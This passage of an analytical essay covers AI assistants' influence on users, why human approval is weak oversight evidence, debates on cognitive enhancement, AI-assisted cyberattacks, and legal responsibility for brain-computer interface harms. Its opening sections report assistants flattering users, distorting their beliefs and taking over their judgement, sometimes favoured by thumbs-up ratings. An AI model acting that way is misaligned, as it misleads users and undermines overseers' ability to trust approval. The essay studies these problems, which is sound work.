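Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

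These figures are rough. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a difference of one level could still mean confusing moderate with severe. Because severe cases are so rare, small errors matter a great deal. If the model wrongly labelled 0.05 per cent of all conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent it labelled severe.

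The ratings also mostly describe a risk of harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in even fewer cases. In about 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they seemed to regret. Some had sent messages the assistant wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me".

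The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret.

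The pattern suggests that users object to harm when they can see it but may otherwise approve of it. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and some people may simply like being told what to do. Experiments on flattery suggest the same pattern. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering responses made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the AI.

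Training on people's ratings could therefore reward an assistant for taking over the user's judgement. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit this behaviour. Choosing the responses that the model scored highest did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

### What approval is worth

Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person to approve what it does. Approval is good evidence only if the person would have refused something bad. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. If half of its answers were right, the chance that an accepted answer was right would be

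$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.927}{0.5 \times 0.927 + 0.5 \times 0.798} \approx 0.54$$

Knowing that someone had accepted an answer would raise the chance that it was right from 50 to only 54 per cent. If that person had received payment and feedback, the chance would rise to about 62 per cent.

The same acceptance rates would change the result of the off-switch game, in which acting without permission was worth 7 to the user and waiting for a perfect judge was worth 9. If the user approved 92.7 per cent of good actions and 79.8 per cent of bad ones, waiting would be worth about 6.7, so even a machine that acted purely in the user's interests would do slightly better not to ask. Acceptance rates from trick puzzles may not carry over to real decisions, but they show that a little carelessness by the user can make asking worse than acting.

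The participants could at least have checked the answers with arithmetic. An overseer is in a weaker position if the system also supplies the standard for checking its work. Suppose a manager asks an assistant what a good safety report should contain, has it write one, and then checks the report against its list. The report will probably pass even if the list leaves out the most serious hazard. Her employer may still hold her responsible, but her approval shows little more than that the assistant's report matches its own list. Sharma and colleagues faced a version of this problem because they used one Claude model to judge conversations with other Claude models, which is why their comparison with human ratings matters.

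Relying on a system may sometimes make someone a better overseer. The accurate algorithm in Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment improved people's judgements, and a manager who had learned from a good assistant might catch faults she would once have missed. But she would probably feel equally confident after learning from a bad one, and participants in the experiment could not tell how strongly the biased algorithm had affected them.

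Asking a user for an opinion before she sees the assistant's answer would only partly help show whether the assistant has changed her judgement, because people's first answers had already shifted in both of Glickman and Sharot's main experiments. A better test would compare her present judgement with decisions she made before she began using the assistant, with cases whose outcomes are now known, or with the judgement of someone who does not use it. People who do not use it will become harder to find as more people rely on the same few assistants.

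## What more capable people could do to others

An augmented person might control their machine perfectly, keep their own values, and still be a danger to everyone else. No implant yet makes anyone powerful enough to pose this danger in practice, so the debate about augmented brains is mostly philosophical. But hackers without implants already use AI agents, and governments have begun to report the results.

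### Cleverness without better morals

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people more intelligent could help to destroy humanity. They had drugs, implants and genetic changes in mind. Their critic Harris (2011), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five claims, which are roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
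2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals gain the means to harm millions of people. Cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to cause such harm, a population of billions is bound to include some of them.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to remove the danger, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore "in one respect for the worse", and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until people find and use effective moral enhancement.

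Persson and Savulescu used "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening people's altruism and sense of justice, through biological methods as well as education. They concluded that research into moral enhancement must accompany research into cognitive enhancement. They also thought a safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, because a single malevolent person who avoided it might cause a catastrophe.

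The third claim depends on numbers, so an illustration with invented figures may help. Suppose that 1 person in 10 million wants to cause a catastrophe. In a population of 8 billion, that is 800 people. If 1 person in 10,000 is able to cause one, the expected number who are both willing and able is

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.08$$

If enhancement raises the share of able people to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 8. The chance that at least one such person exists increases from about 8 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent, even though nobody has become more malevolent.

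The calculation assumes that ability and malevolence are independent. People who want a catastrophe may be less able than average, perhaps because they are too disturbed to finish a long project. If they were a tenth as likely as other people to have the ability, the expected number who have it after enhancement would be 0.8. They might instead be more able than average, because they would seek out enhancement to cause a catastrophe.

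It also assumes that defence does not improve. If half of all attempts succeed at first, the success rate would have to fall to 0.5 per cent to offset the increase from 0.08 people to 8. Moral enhancement could offset the increase by itself only if it cut the number of people who want a catastrophe from 800 to 8. If it worked on 90 per cent of them, 80 would remain, and there would still be a better than even chance that at least one of them could act.

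### Whether harm is easier than benefit

Persson and Savulescu's first example was the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007, mostly within minutes. They thought it was almost never possible to save that many lives so quickly. Harris called this "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more, and in December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccines have saved far more lives, partly by eradicating smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century.

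Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that a rescuer has to find people who are already in danger. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many lives. The campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas spreading a disease takes less organisation and medical knowledge than preventing it. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stands only while nearly all of them stay in place. They call the worst case Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. No single act could guarantee that worthwhile life continues.

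Persson and Savulescu are probably right that people have more opportunities to kill than to rescue. But opportunity alone predicts little, since hundreds of millions of people drive and hardly any of them use a car as a weapon. The two philosophers mention that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from killing the people who depend on them. These measures sometimes fail, and society survives because each failure does limited damage. It might not survive a failure that caused Ultimate Harm, so their first claim matters most for the rarest and largest harms.

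Harris's point about vaccines is stronger than his point about heroic passengers. A vaccine protects people against every later attempt to spread the same disease. Persson and Savulescu answer that an attacker could choose another disease. Defence therefore has to be broad as well as quick, and it is hard to predict whether more intelligent scientists would achieve that before more intelligent attackers found a gap.

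### The costs of waiting

Enhancement might also strengthen defence. Harris calls it "our best prospect of self-defence", because it could speed up work on vaccines, climate change and ways to divert asteroids. Delay would lead to deaths, since people die every day of diseases that faster science might have cured. He adds that a catastrophe could happen without malice. Under the figures above, the number of people able to cause one rises from 800,000 to 80 million. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance of doing so by accident in a given year, accidental catastrophes would go from an average of one every 125 years to four every five years. Moral enhancement would do little to prevent honest mistakes, but cognitive enhancement might make them less common.

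Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence is dangerous. They say that moral enhancement is necessary, but do not claim that it is sufficient. They also say they do not want to put cognitive enhancement on hold, because the search for moral enhancement may need faster science. "Why can't we have both?" they ask. This position is reasonable, but it makes their warning less useful as a guide to action. If both kinds of research should go ahead, it matters which produces results first, and they admit that moral enhancement may take too long.

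*The perils of failing to enhance*, by Fenton, had already described the problem as "damned if you do, damned if you don't". Scientific progress could give malevolent people better weapons, but without it nobody will discover how to make people less malevolent. Fenton also disputes Persson and Savulescu's analogy with a lottery that offers a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. They thought it "almost crazy" to enter such a lottery, and likened the small gain to what science can still add to an already high quality of life. Fenton replies that many people do not have a high quality of life, and that the gain could be very large for someone facing disease or crop failure.

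Persson and Savulescu responded that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves special weight. That may be right, but it does not clearly count against enhancement. If more capable scientists are needed to stop a disaster such as climate change, which is Fenton's example, then refusing enhancement also risks catastrophe, and that risk deserves the same weight.

Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, question whether cognitive enhancement can be separated from moral enhancement. They argue that thinking well involves wisdom as well as knowledge. They imagine Derek, who knows a great deal because he memorises sports statistics all day, but can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. His intellectual life is going badly despite his knowledge. Wisdom is also a moral good, they say, and most philosophers who write about it hold that a wise person cannot be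 wicked. They also argue that moral emotions such as gratitude involve judgements, so nobody could improve people's morals without improving some of their thinking.

This describes ideal enhancement well but offers less reassurance about real products. A drug could improve memory without making anyone wiser, and better memory alone could help a malevolent chemist. Carter and Gordon's practical advice is more useful. They suggest setting aside the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and asking what each enhancement would do, including whether it would make people treat each other better or worse and whether it would make destructive technology easier to create or use.

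Harris also worries that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a virtuous person does today. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they defend a more drastic idea called the God Machine, a computer that would predict people's decisions and prevent morally atrocious acts. They argue that people would keep extensive freedom and that protecting victims would justify the loss of the rest. The machine would stop the last malevolent person, but whoever decided which acts were atrocious would have power over everyone else.

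### Attackers with ordinary brains

The second claim, that technology gives the means of harm to more people, no longer depends on predictions about enhanced brains. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combine ready-made software for running AI agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Developers originally designed the software to help organisations test their own defences. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than human attackers without such tools, and they cost little to run in large numbers. The FBI has warned that one of these tools, Artex, is used by criminals and state-sponsored groups.

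The details are less alarming than one might expect from Persson and Savulescu's argument. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions may not be. So far AI has mainly made familiar attacks cheaper and quicker. On 1 December, however, the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

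Defenders are also improving, as Harris would expect. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also expects AI to help defenders strengthen their systems and detect threats.

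But attackers and defenders cannot use AI in the same way, as the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down part of a hospital's network may hurt patients. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that serious defenders eventually adopted the automated hacking tools of the 2000s, but argues that the most disruptive effects often come before defenders adapt. Harris may therefore be right about the long run, and Persson and Savulescu about the next few years.

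The reports cover the third claim, about the malevolent few, in less detail. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that about 75 per cent were linked to states. Those figures predate the autumn rise and cover only one kind of target, but they aren't evidence that lone fanatics are the main problem. According to the NCSC's annual review, AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want.

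Most attackers want money, secrets or influence, and there are far more of them than people who want a catastrophe. Suppose 1 person in 1,000, or 8 million people worldwide, would steal online if they could. If the share of them able to do it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the number of capable thieves rises from 800 to 80,000. An increase in ordinary crime is a much safer prediction than a catastrophe, and it doesn't depend on anyone wanting one.

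None of this requires a change to the brain, so a ban on cognitive enhancement would not have prevented it. AI agents are easier to restrain than enhanced people in one respect, because the company providing them can keep records of what its customers do and close their accounts. Nobody has that kind of control over a thief whose memory a drug has improved, or over an open model that people have already copied. An implant would fall somewhere in between. Its maker might be able to monitor it or switch it off, which would limit misuse by the owner but give the maker power over the owner.

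### Who gets augmented first

One way to keep dangerous abilities from malevolent people is to augment very few people. If only 1,000 people were augmented, the expected number among them who wanted a catastrophe would be 0.0001 under the earlier assumptions. But a group of ambitious or overconfident people could do a great deal of harm without wanting a catastrophe if nobody else could keep up with them. Limiting access makes misuse less likely but concentrates power, so a rule that reduces one of these dangers will often increase the other.

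Some of this inequality already exists in cyberattacks. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open models. A company that develops a powerful assistant or implant could also use it before selling it, and would know more about its weaknesses than any customer.

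An early lead does not always last. Suppose that everyone's abilities grow by 10 per cent a year and that augmentation makes one group 30 per cent more capable, once. After 20 years the group is still 30 per cent ahead. But if augmentation also helps the group to invent better augmentation, so that its abilities grow by 15 per cent a year, then even without a head start its advantage after 20 years is

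$$\left(\frac{1.15}{1.10}\right)^{20} \approx 2.4$$

and after 30 years it is about 3.8. These rates are invented too. Software could improve much faster than this, and genetic enhancement much more slowly, because each new generation takes about 20 years to grow up.

Rivals can also copy enhancements. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, partly because Soviet spies stole its designs. And the people who are ahead may want others to catch up. Fenton cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan's point that some enhancements are worth more to each person when other people have them, as telephones are. Scientists, for example, benefit from having clever colleagues. Leaders in finance and war have the least reason to share, because traders and generals benefit when their opponents are slow.

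Armies have shown interest in augmenting healthy people. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to develop brain interfaces that able-bodied service members could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling drones. In 2021 a joint British and German defence study, *Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm*, suggested that countries might ultimately decide whether to use augmentation based more on national interest than on ethical argument. Each country may feel compelled to go ahead because it expects its rivals to. Neither the announcement nor the study is evidence that an army has a working augmentation. Weapons controlled through a brain interface would also raise separate questions under the law of war.

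Past military use of drugs and vaccines shows how little choice soldiers may have. US Air Force pilots who took amphetamines to stay awake on long missions signed a form to confirm that they did so voluntarily, but under the same form a commander could treat a pilot who declined as unfit to fly the mission. In 1998 the US armed forces began compulsory anthrax vaccination, and they punished people who refused, some by court martial. An implant would be far more intrusive than a vaccine, and a soldier might depend on the army to maintain it even after leaving. Soldiers would find it harder than civilians to exercise any right to refuse augmentation.

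The anthrax case also shows that a court can restrain an army. In 2004 a federal judge stopped the compulsory programme because the regulator had not properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax. The judge did not have to know more about biological weapons than the army did, because the regulator's procedures were public and the army obeyed the order.

### How people check experts and rulers

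Courts have long judged people who know more than the judges do. They can decide whether a surgeon was negligent, for example, by hearing from other surgeons. This works because the other surgeons understand the operation and do not all work for the same hospital. If one company employed every person with a certain augmentation, a court could not find an independent expert who understood their work. It could ask an AI system instead, but that would help only if the system was good enough to assess the work and the company had not built it.

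Inspectors, too, may see only what someone chooses to show them. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but it missed a secret weapons programme that was discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The inspectors had too little access, though they were no less intelligent than Iraq's scientists. More access would also help with inspecting augmented people, particularly if inspectors could count physical things such as computers, laboratories and chemical supplies. They would have more difficulty with a plan held only in people's heads, or with a design whose danger they did not recognise.

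Voters usually judge governments by results, and they can vote one out without understanding its budget. Judging by results is harder when a policy's harm takes decades to appear or when officials are very good at explaining it away. An augmented politician might explain harm away while sincerely believing her explanation, and voters might have no way to tell whether it was sound or just persuasive.

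People have checked rulers more by being able to refuse them than by understanding them. Charles I governed England without Parliament for 11 years, but he had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but elite troops declined to do it, and the coup collapsed within days. Parliament and the troops didn't have to be cleverer than these leaders to check them, because the leaders couldn't act without their cooperation.

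Augmentation would weaken this kind of check if it allowed a few people to do the work of many. A government that used AI agents to run its offices and machines to fight would need fewer clerks and soldiers, so fewer people could refuse to cooperate. Coupling soldiers to machines could also make refusal less likely if a commander controlled the settings of a device that made them calmer or more willing. For now, anyone with an implant still needs surgeons, electricity and spare parts, and an unaugmented police officer can arrest them. A company or an army with its own hospitals, factories and power stations would be much harder to refuse.

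## Who is responsible for what a person and a machine do together

A police officer can arrest someone with an implant, but a court then has to decide what that person did. A responsibility gap arises when a person and a machine together cause harm that nobody clearly chose, and no person or body could fairly be held responsible for it. Courts have ruled on harm from AI assistants, but none seems to have ruled on harm done through a BCI, so most of the arguments concern imagined cases.

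### A wheelchair, a bystander and an unhelpful log

Suppose Nora, who is paralysed, steers a wheelchair through a brain implant. The chair also has cameras and software that can steer around obstacles. In a crowded shopping centre, it swings left and breaks a man's leg. The log records the turn but doesn't show whether the cause was Nora's command, a misreading of it or the software's own steering.

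At least four things could have happened:

1. The decoder made an error. Nora wanted to go right, and the decoder's output was "left".
2. A passing thought became a command. The man had pushed in front of her, and for a moment she pictured running into him. She never decided to do it.
3. The machine overrode her. She was steering straight ahead, and the software swerved to avoid a step that was not there.
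4. Stimulation had changed her mood. Her implant also treats depression, and that morning it had left her elated and impatient. She chose to squeeze past the man at full speed.

Wolkenstein, Jox and Friedrich (2018), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, attribute the potential gap to this uncertainty under shared control, and add that even experts may not understand how a decoder works. They think this opacity matters less when the decoder's mistakes affect only the user, and more when they affect other people, such as someone hit by a wheelchair.

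### A voluntary act and a guilty mind

To convict someone of a serious crime, a court usually needs both a voluntary act and a guilty mind, such as an intention to cause harm or a conscious decision to risk it. The first requirement is hard to apply to BCIs, because lawyers have traditionally defined an act as a willed movement of the body. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, defines an act as "a bodily movement". Nora's body never moved, so the definition, taken literally, would let her run the man down on purpose without committing a crime.

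A court might treat a prosthetic arm as part of its wearer's body, but it could hardly do the same with a drone several miles away. Philosophical theories of action can accommodate the drone more easily. On one common theory, an event is someone's action if their intention caused it in the right way. On another, to act is basically to try, and neither theory requires the person to use their muscles. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, in *When Thinking is Doing*, would broaden the legal definition of action and treat most BCI actions like any others. They add that some may deserve a different ethical judgement, because users have limited control over a device through their brain states and cannot always foresee what it will do.

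A careless amendment could punish people for their thoughts. If it defined an act as any mental event with an effect in the world, Nora's momentary picture of a collision would count. A safer definition would cover only what a person does deliberately, such as imagining a hand movement in order to steer. Even then, BCI users would lose a freedom that everyone else has, because someone whose robotic arm responds to imagined movements cannot safely imagine throwing a punch.

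Prosecutors can also look further back for a voluntary act. In 1956 New York's highest court held that a driver who knew he was prone to seizures could face trial for killing four children when he had a seizure at the wheel, because he had chosen to drive. If Nora knew that her decoder often misread her in crowds and went into a crowd at full speed, that choice might be enough, whatever happened just before the collision.

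Without that knowledge, Nora commits no crime if the decoder misread her or the machine overrode her, because she never willed the turn. She also lacks a guilty mind if the cause was a passing thought, since picturing a collision is different from deciding to cause one. However, the recording might look just like a command.

The altered mood is harder, because Nora did choose to take the risk. In 1994 the House of Lords considered the case of a man who said he had committed a sexual offence only because somebody had secretly drugged him. The judges held that an intent caused by drugs is still an intent. On that reasoning Nora's elation would not excuse her, though it might reduce her sentence. The Dutch stimulation patient, who had delusions, might have had a defence of insanity.

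A milder influence might give no defence. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes a "cognitive autocorrect", in which a closed-loop device adjusts soldiers' thinking while they still feel in control. Such a soldier could meet the legal test for intention without being an accountable principal, because the desires behind the intention would not be the soldier's own.

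Prosecutors may want to use brain data to establish what a user intended. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states ban the compulsory use in justice systems of decoding said to reveal thoughts, intentions or memories. He would require explicit consent that the person can withdraw, but his recommendations do not bind governments (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems*, 2026). Under such rules Nora could probably offer a decoding of her brain activity in her own defence, but nobody could force her to undergo one. It would be weak evidence, because the accuracy of decoding is part of what the court has to decide.

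### Carelessness and defective products

The injured man may care more about compensation than punishment. To win a negligence claim against Nora, he must show that she owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and injured him as a result. Kiel-Chisholm (2024), in *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, works through a similar case in Australian law, in which a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs fails to give way and hits another car. The driver owes other people the same duty as any other driver. The court then asks whether the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. It weighs the probability and seriousness of the harm against the burden of avoiding it and the usefulness of the activity. For a BCI user, sensible precautions include training with the device and learning its limits.

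Suppose crossing the crowd at full speed carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an injury that costs £50,000, an average cost of £5 per crossing. If a slow mode would remove nearly all of the risk and delay Nora by two minutes, she should probably use it. Staying at home would also remove the risk, but it would be far worse for her than losing £5, so a court should not expect it.

Courts usually make few allowances for individual limitations. An English court decided in 1971 that a learner driver must meet the standard of a competent driver. Kiel-Chisholm suggests that BCI users could have their own standard, as children do, because a decoder does not work as well as a biological limb. This would help Nora, but the man would bear the loss if she met the lower standard and not the ordinary one.

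Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Liabilities of Users of Brain-Computer Interfaces*, take a stricter view, based mainly on European civil law. They conclude that the user will usually be responsible, even if a computer with self-learning algorithms controlled the harmful movement. In their view, a user is negligent if she used a machine that might foreseeably do something unforeseeable. Under that test alone, almost anyone who uses a learning device would be negligent, however careful they were, so Kiel-Chisholm's question about precautions is a fairer limit. Bublitz and colleagues themselves suggest reconsidering negligence for devices that restore a lost function. For compensation, they favour strict liability, under which the user pays whether or not she was careless.

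The man could also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. He would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, a guide from the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the example of a voice-activated device that injures someone by misinterpreting a command, which is similar to a decoding error.

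The directive also covers cases where the log is unhelpful. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

But the idea of a defect suits a stable product better than one that keeps changing. If Nora and her decoder have been adapting to each other for a year, an error may come from the combination of the two, and engineers may be unable to reproduce it with another user. A decoder that misreads 2 commands in 100 may also be no worse than its maker promised. The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning, but it does not set an acceptable error rate.

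In the United States, the claim might also fail if the device's maker complied with the FDA's requirements. The American Council on Science and Health's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It* explains that such compliance often prevents people from suing the maker of a medical device directly. If Nora was not careless either, the man might receive no compensation.

General principles suggest roughly these results, though the details differ between countries:

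| What happened | Crime by Nora | Negligence by Nora | Claim against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder misread her | No, unless she knowingly took a serious risk | Only if she skipped a reasonable precaution | Strong if errors were more common than people could expect |
| A passing thought became a command | No | Possible if she ignored her training | Strong if a simple confirmation step would have prevented it |
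| The machine overrode her | No | Unlikely, unless she chose an unsuitable setting | Strong |
| Stimulation changed her mood | Possible, because she chose to take the risk | Likely, because courts seldom make allowances for mood | Possible if the maker gave no warning |

### How much of a gap remains

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap, arguing that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly responsible for everything it does. Several writers think the problem is overstated for BCIs. Bublitz and colleagues find that existing legal principles give an answer in most scenarios. Gerd Grübler argued in 2011 that people can be responsible for an event without controlling every detail of it. Someone who throws a ball through a window is responsible for breaking it, even though she did not choose where each splinter would land.

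Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that we can judge whether a user is culpable without knowing whether the device decoded her intention correctly. He would judge her actions with the device like actions performed with ordinary, if complex, tools.

The comparison works well for a decoding error. If Nora was trying to avoid the man and had taken proper care, she is not to blame, whatever the decoder output. If she was trying to hit him and a software fault happened to send the chair the same way, she is still culpable for trying. But witnesses can usually tell what a driver is trying to do from her hands on the wheel, whereas Nora's attempt leaves hardly any trace outside the device whose accuracy is in dispute. The comparison is also less helpful if stimulation altered Nora's mood, because an ordinary tool does not change what its user wants.

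Courts have treated AI assistants much like tools. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In both cases a written record showed what the software had produced, and it was easy to see who should have checked it.

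With Nora's chair, much of the remaining gap is a problem of proof. Suppose an expert puts the chance that the cause was a decoding error at 30 per cent, a passing thought at 20, an override at 35 and an altered mood at 15. Civil courts normally ask whether a claim is more likely than not. If Nora was careless only in the case of an altered mood, the man loses against her, because 15 per cent is too low. If the manufacturer is liable for both decoding errors and overrides, he could win against it without knowing which occurred, because together they make up 65 per cent. But if a decoding error at the advertised rate is not a defect, only the 35 per cent chance of an override counts against the manufacturer. He then loses against both Nora and the manufacturer, although the chair certainly broke his leg.

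Making either Nora or the manufacturer strictly liable would get him his money, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame. If nobody did, a criminal court should acquit, even if the public wants someone punished.

### Control on paper

Many people who worry about responsibility gaps call for meaningful human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. Tracking requires that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

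The chair can track Nora's reasons without a command for every movement. If it brakes for a toddler she has not noticed, it responds to a reason she would certainly accept, so an override can be consistent with meaningful control, though not when the software swerves to avoid an imaginary step. A chair that acts on a passing thought does not track her reasons, because the thought was never one of them. If stimulation has changed her mood, the chair may still track her reasons perfectly. The conditions then rule out the result only if somebody decides that reasons produced by a stimulator do not count.

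The tracing condition is easy to satisfy on paper. Suppose the manufacturer gives Nora a mental "stop" command and states in the manual that she is responsible for the chair at all times. The chair is moving at 1.5 metres a second when it swerves towards the man, who is 1.2 metres away, so it will hit him in 0.8 seconds. Nora needs 0.3 seconds to notice, and the decoder needs another second of clear signal to recognise the command. By then the chair would have travelled almost 2 metres, so Nora could not have used the command in time.

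The human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can be divided. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have prevented the crash. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The example is imperfect because she was at fault in a way that Nora was not, but Uber had given her the job of watching an automated system, and people who do that are known to lose attention.

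A faulty record can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Between 1999 and 2015, British prosecutors brought cases against more than 900 people who ran post offices, after accounting software showed shortfalls that often did not exist. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the accused had little means of finding such evidence. A BCI user would have the same difficulty if a log attributed a decoder's mistake to her without indicating any uncertainty.

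### Weapons triggered by the brain

The stakes are higher when the device is a weapon. The ICRC's *Warfare at the speed of thought* (2025) treats the use of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in military systems as imminent, though no army is known to have used brain-controlled weapons in battle. *The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare*, a book by the retired air commodore William Boothby, has prompted a series of commentaries on liability for weapons controlled through a BCI, the hacking of soldiers' implants and the use of brain measurements on detainees. The Lieber Institute's *Emerging Technologies* page lists these commentaries.

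*Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) compares two imagined ways to control a machine gun on an unmanned vehicle. In the first, a soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, chooses a target and fires by imagining that he is pressing a button. In the second, he sees images of the surroundings in rapid succession. An implant detects his brain's response to a target about 250 to 500 milliseconds after the image appears, and the gun fires before he is aware of having seen anything.

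States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of every new weapon and means of warfare under Article 36. Koecke argues that the review of this gun would have to include the soldier, because the gun does not work without its operator's brain, whereas anyone can fire a captured rifle. The soldier becomes part of a weapon system but remains a combatant with a combatant's duties.

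Soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Koecke borrows an example of a man without a uniform who fires a rifle near a platoon. He looks like an attacker, but he has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier who fires by conscious command can hesitate and look again. With the faster design, the soldier's brain may respond to the rifle and trigger the gun before he can consider anything else.

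Even an accurate detector could do badly at this task. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 shows a lawful target, and the system fires at 90 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of everything else. At four images a second, it would process 10,000 images in about 42 minutes. It would fire at 9 of the 10 targets and at about 100 people or things that were not targets, so more than nine shots in ten would be mistakes.

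Koecke concludes that the faster weapon, which fires on a soldier's unconscious responses, would be unlawful in itself, while the consciously controlled one could be lawful. Good test results would not change this conclusion, even if the soldier reviewed his unconscious choices afterwards and agreed with nearly all of them. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious precaution. An army cannot plead that combat has become too fast if its own choice of weapon made it so. Koecke then asks whether the soldier can supervise his unconscious responses. He can understand the system, choose when to use it and switch it off at any time, but he cannot veto a particular shot, because the signal that fires the gun comes before his awareness.

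The argument assumes that a soldier's unconscious choices can never be better than his conscious ones, which nobody has shown. People also consciously talk themselves into unlawful decisions. But the conclusion about the veto does not depend on that assumption, and this conclusion suggests a better design, in which the fast brain response points the camera at a possible target and the soldier then decides whether to fire. He would search faster and still be able to notice the wolf.

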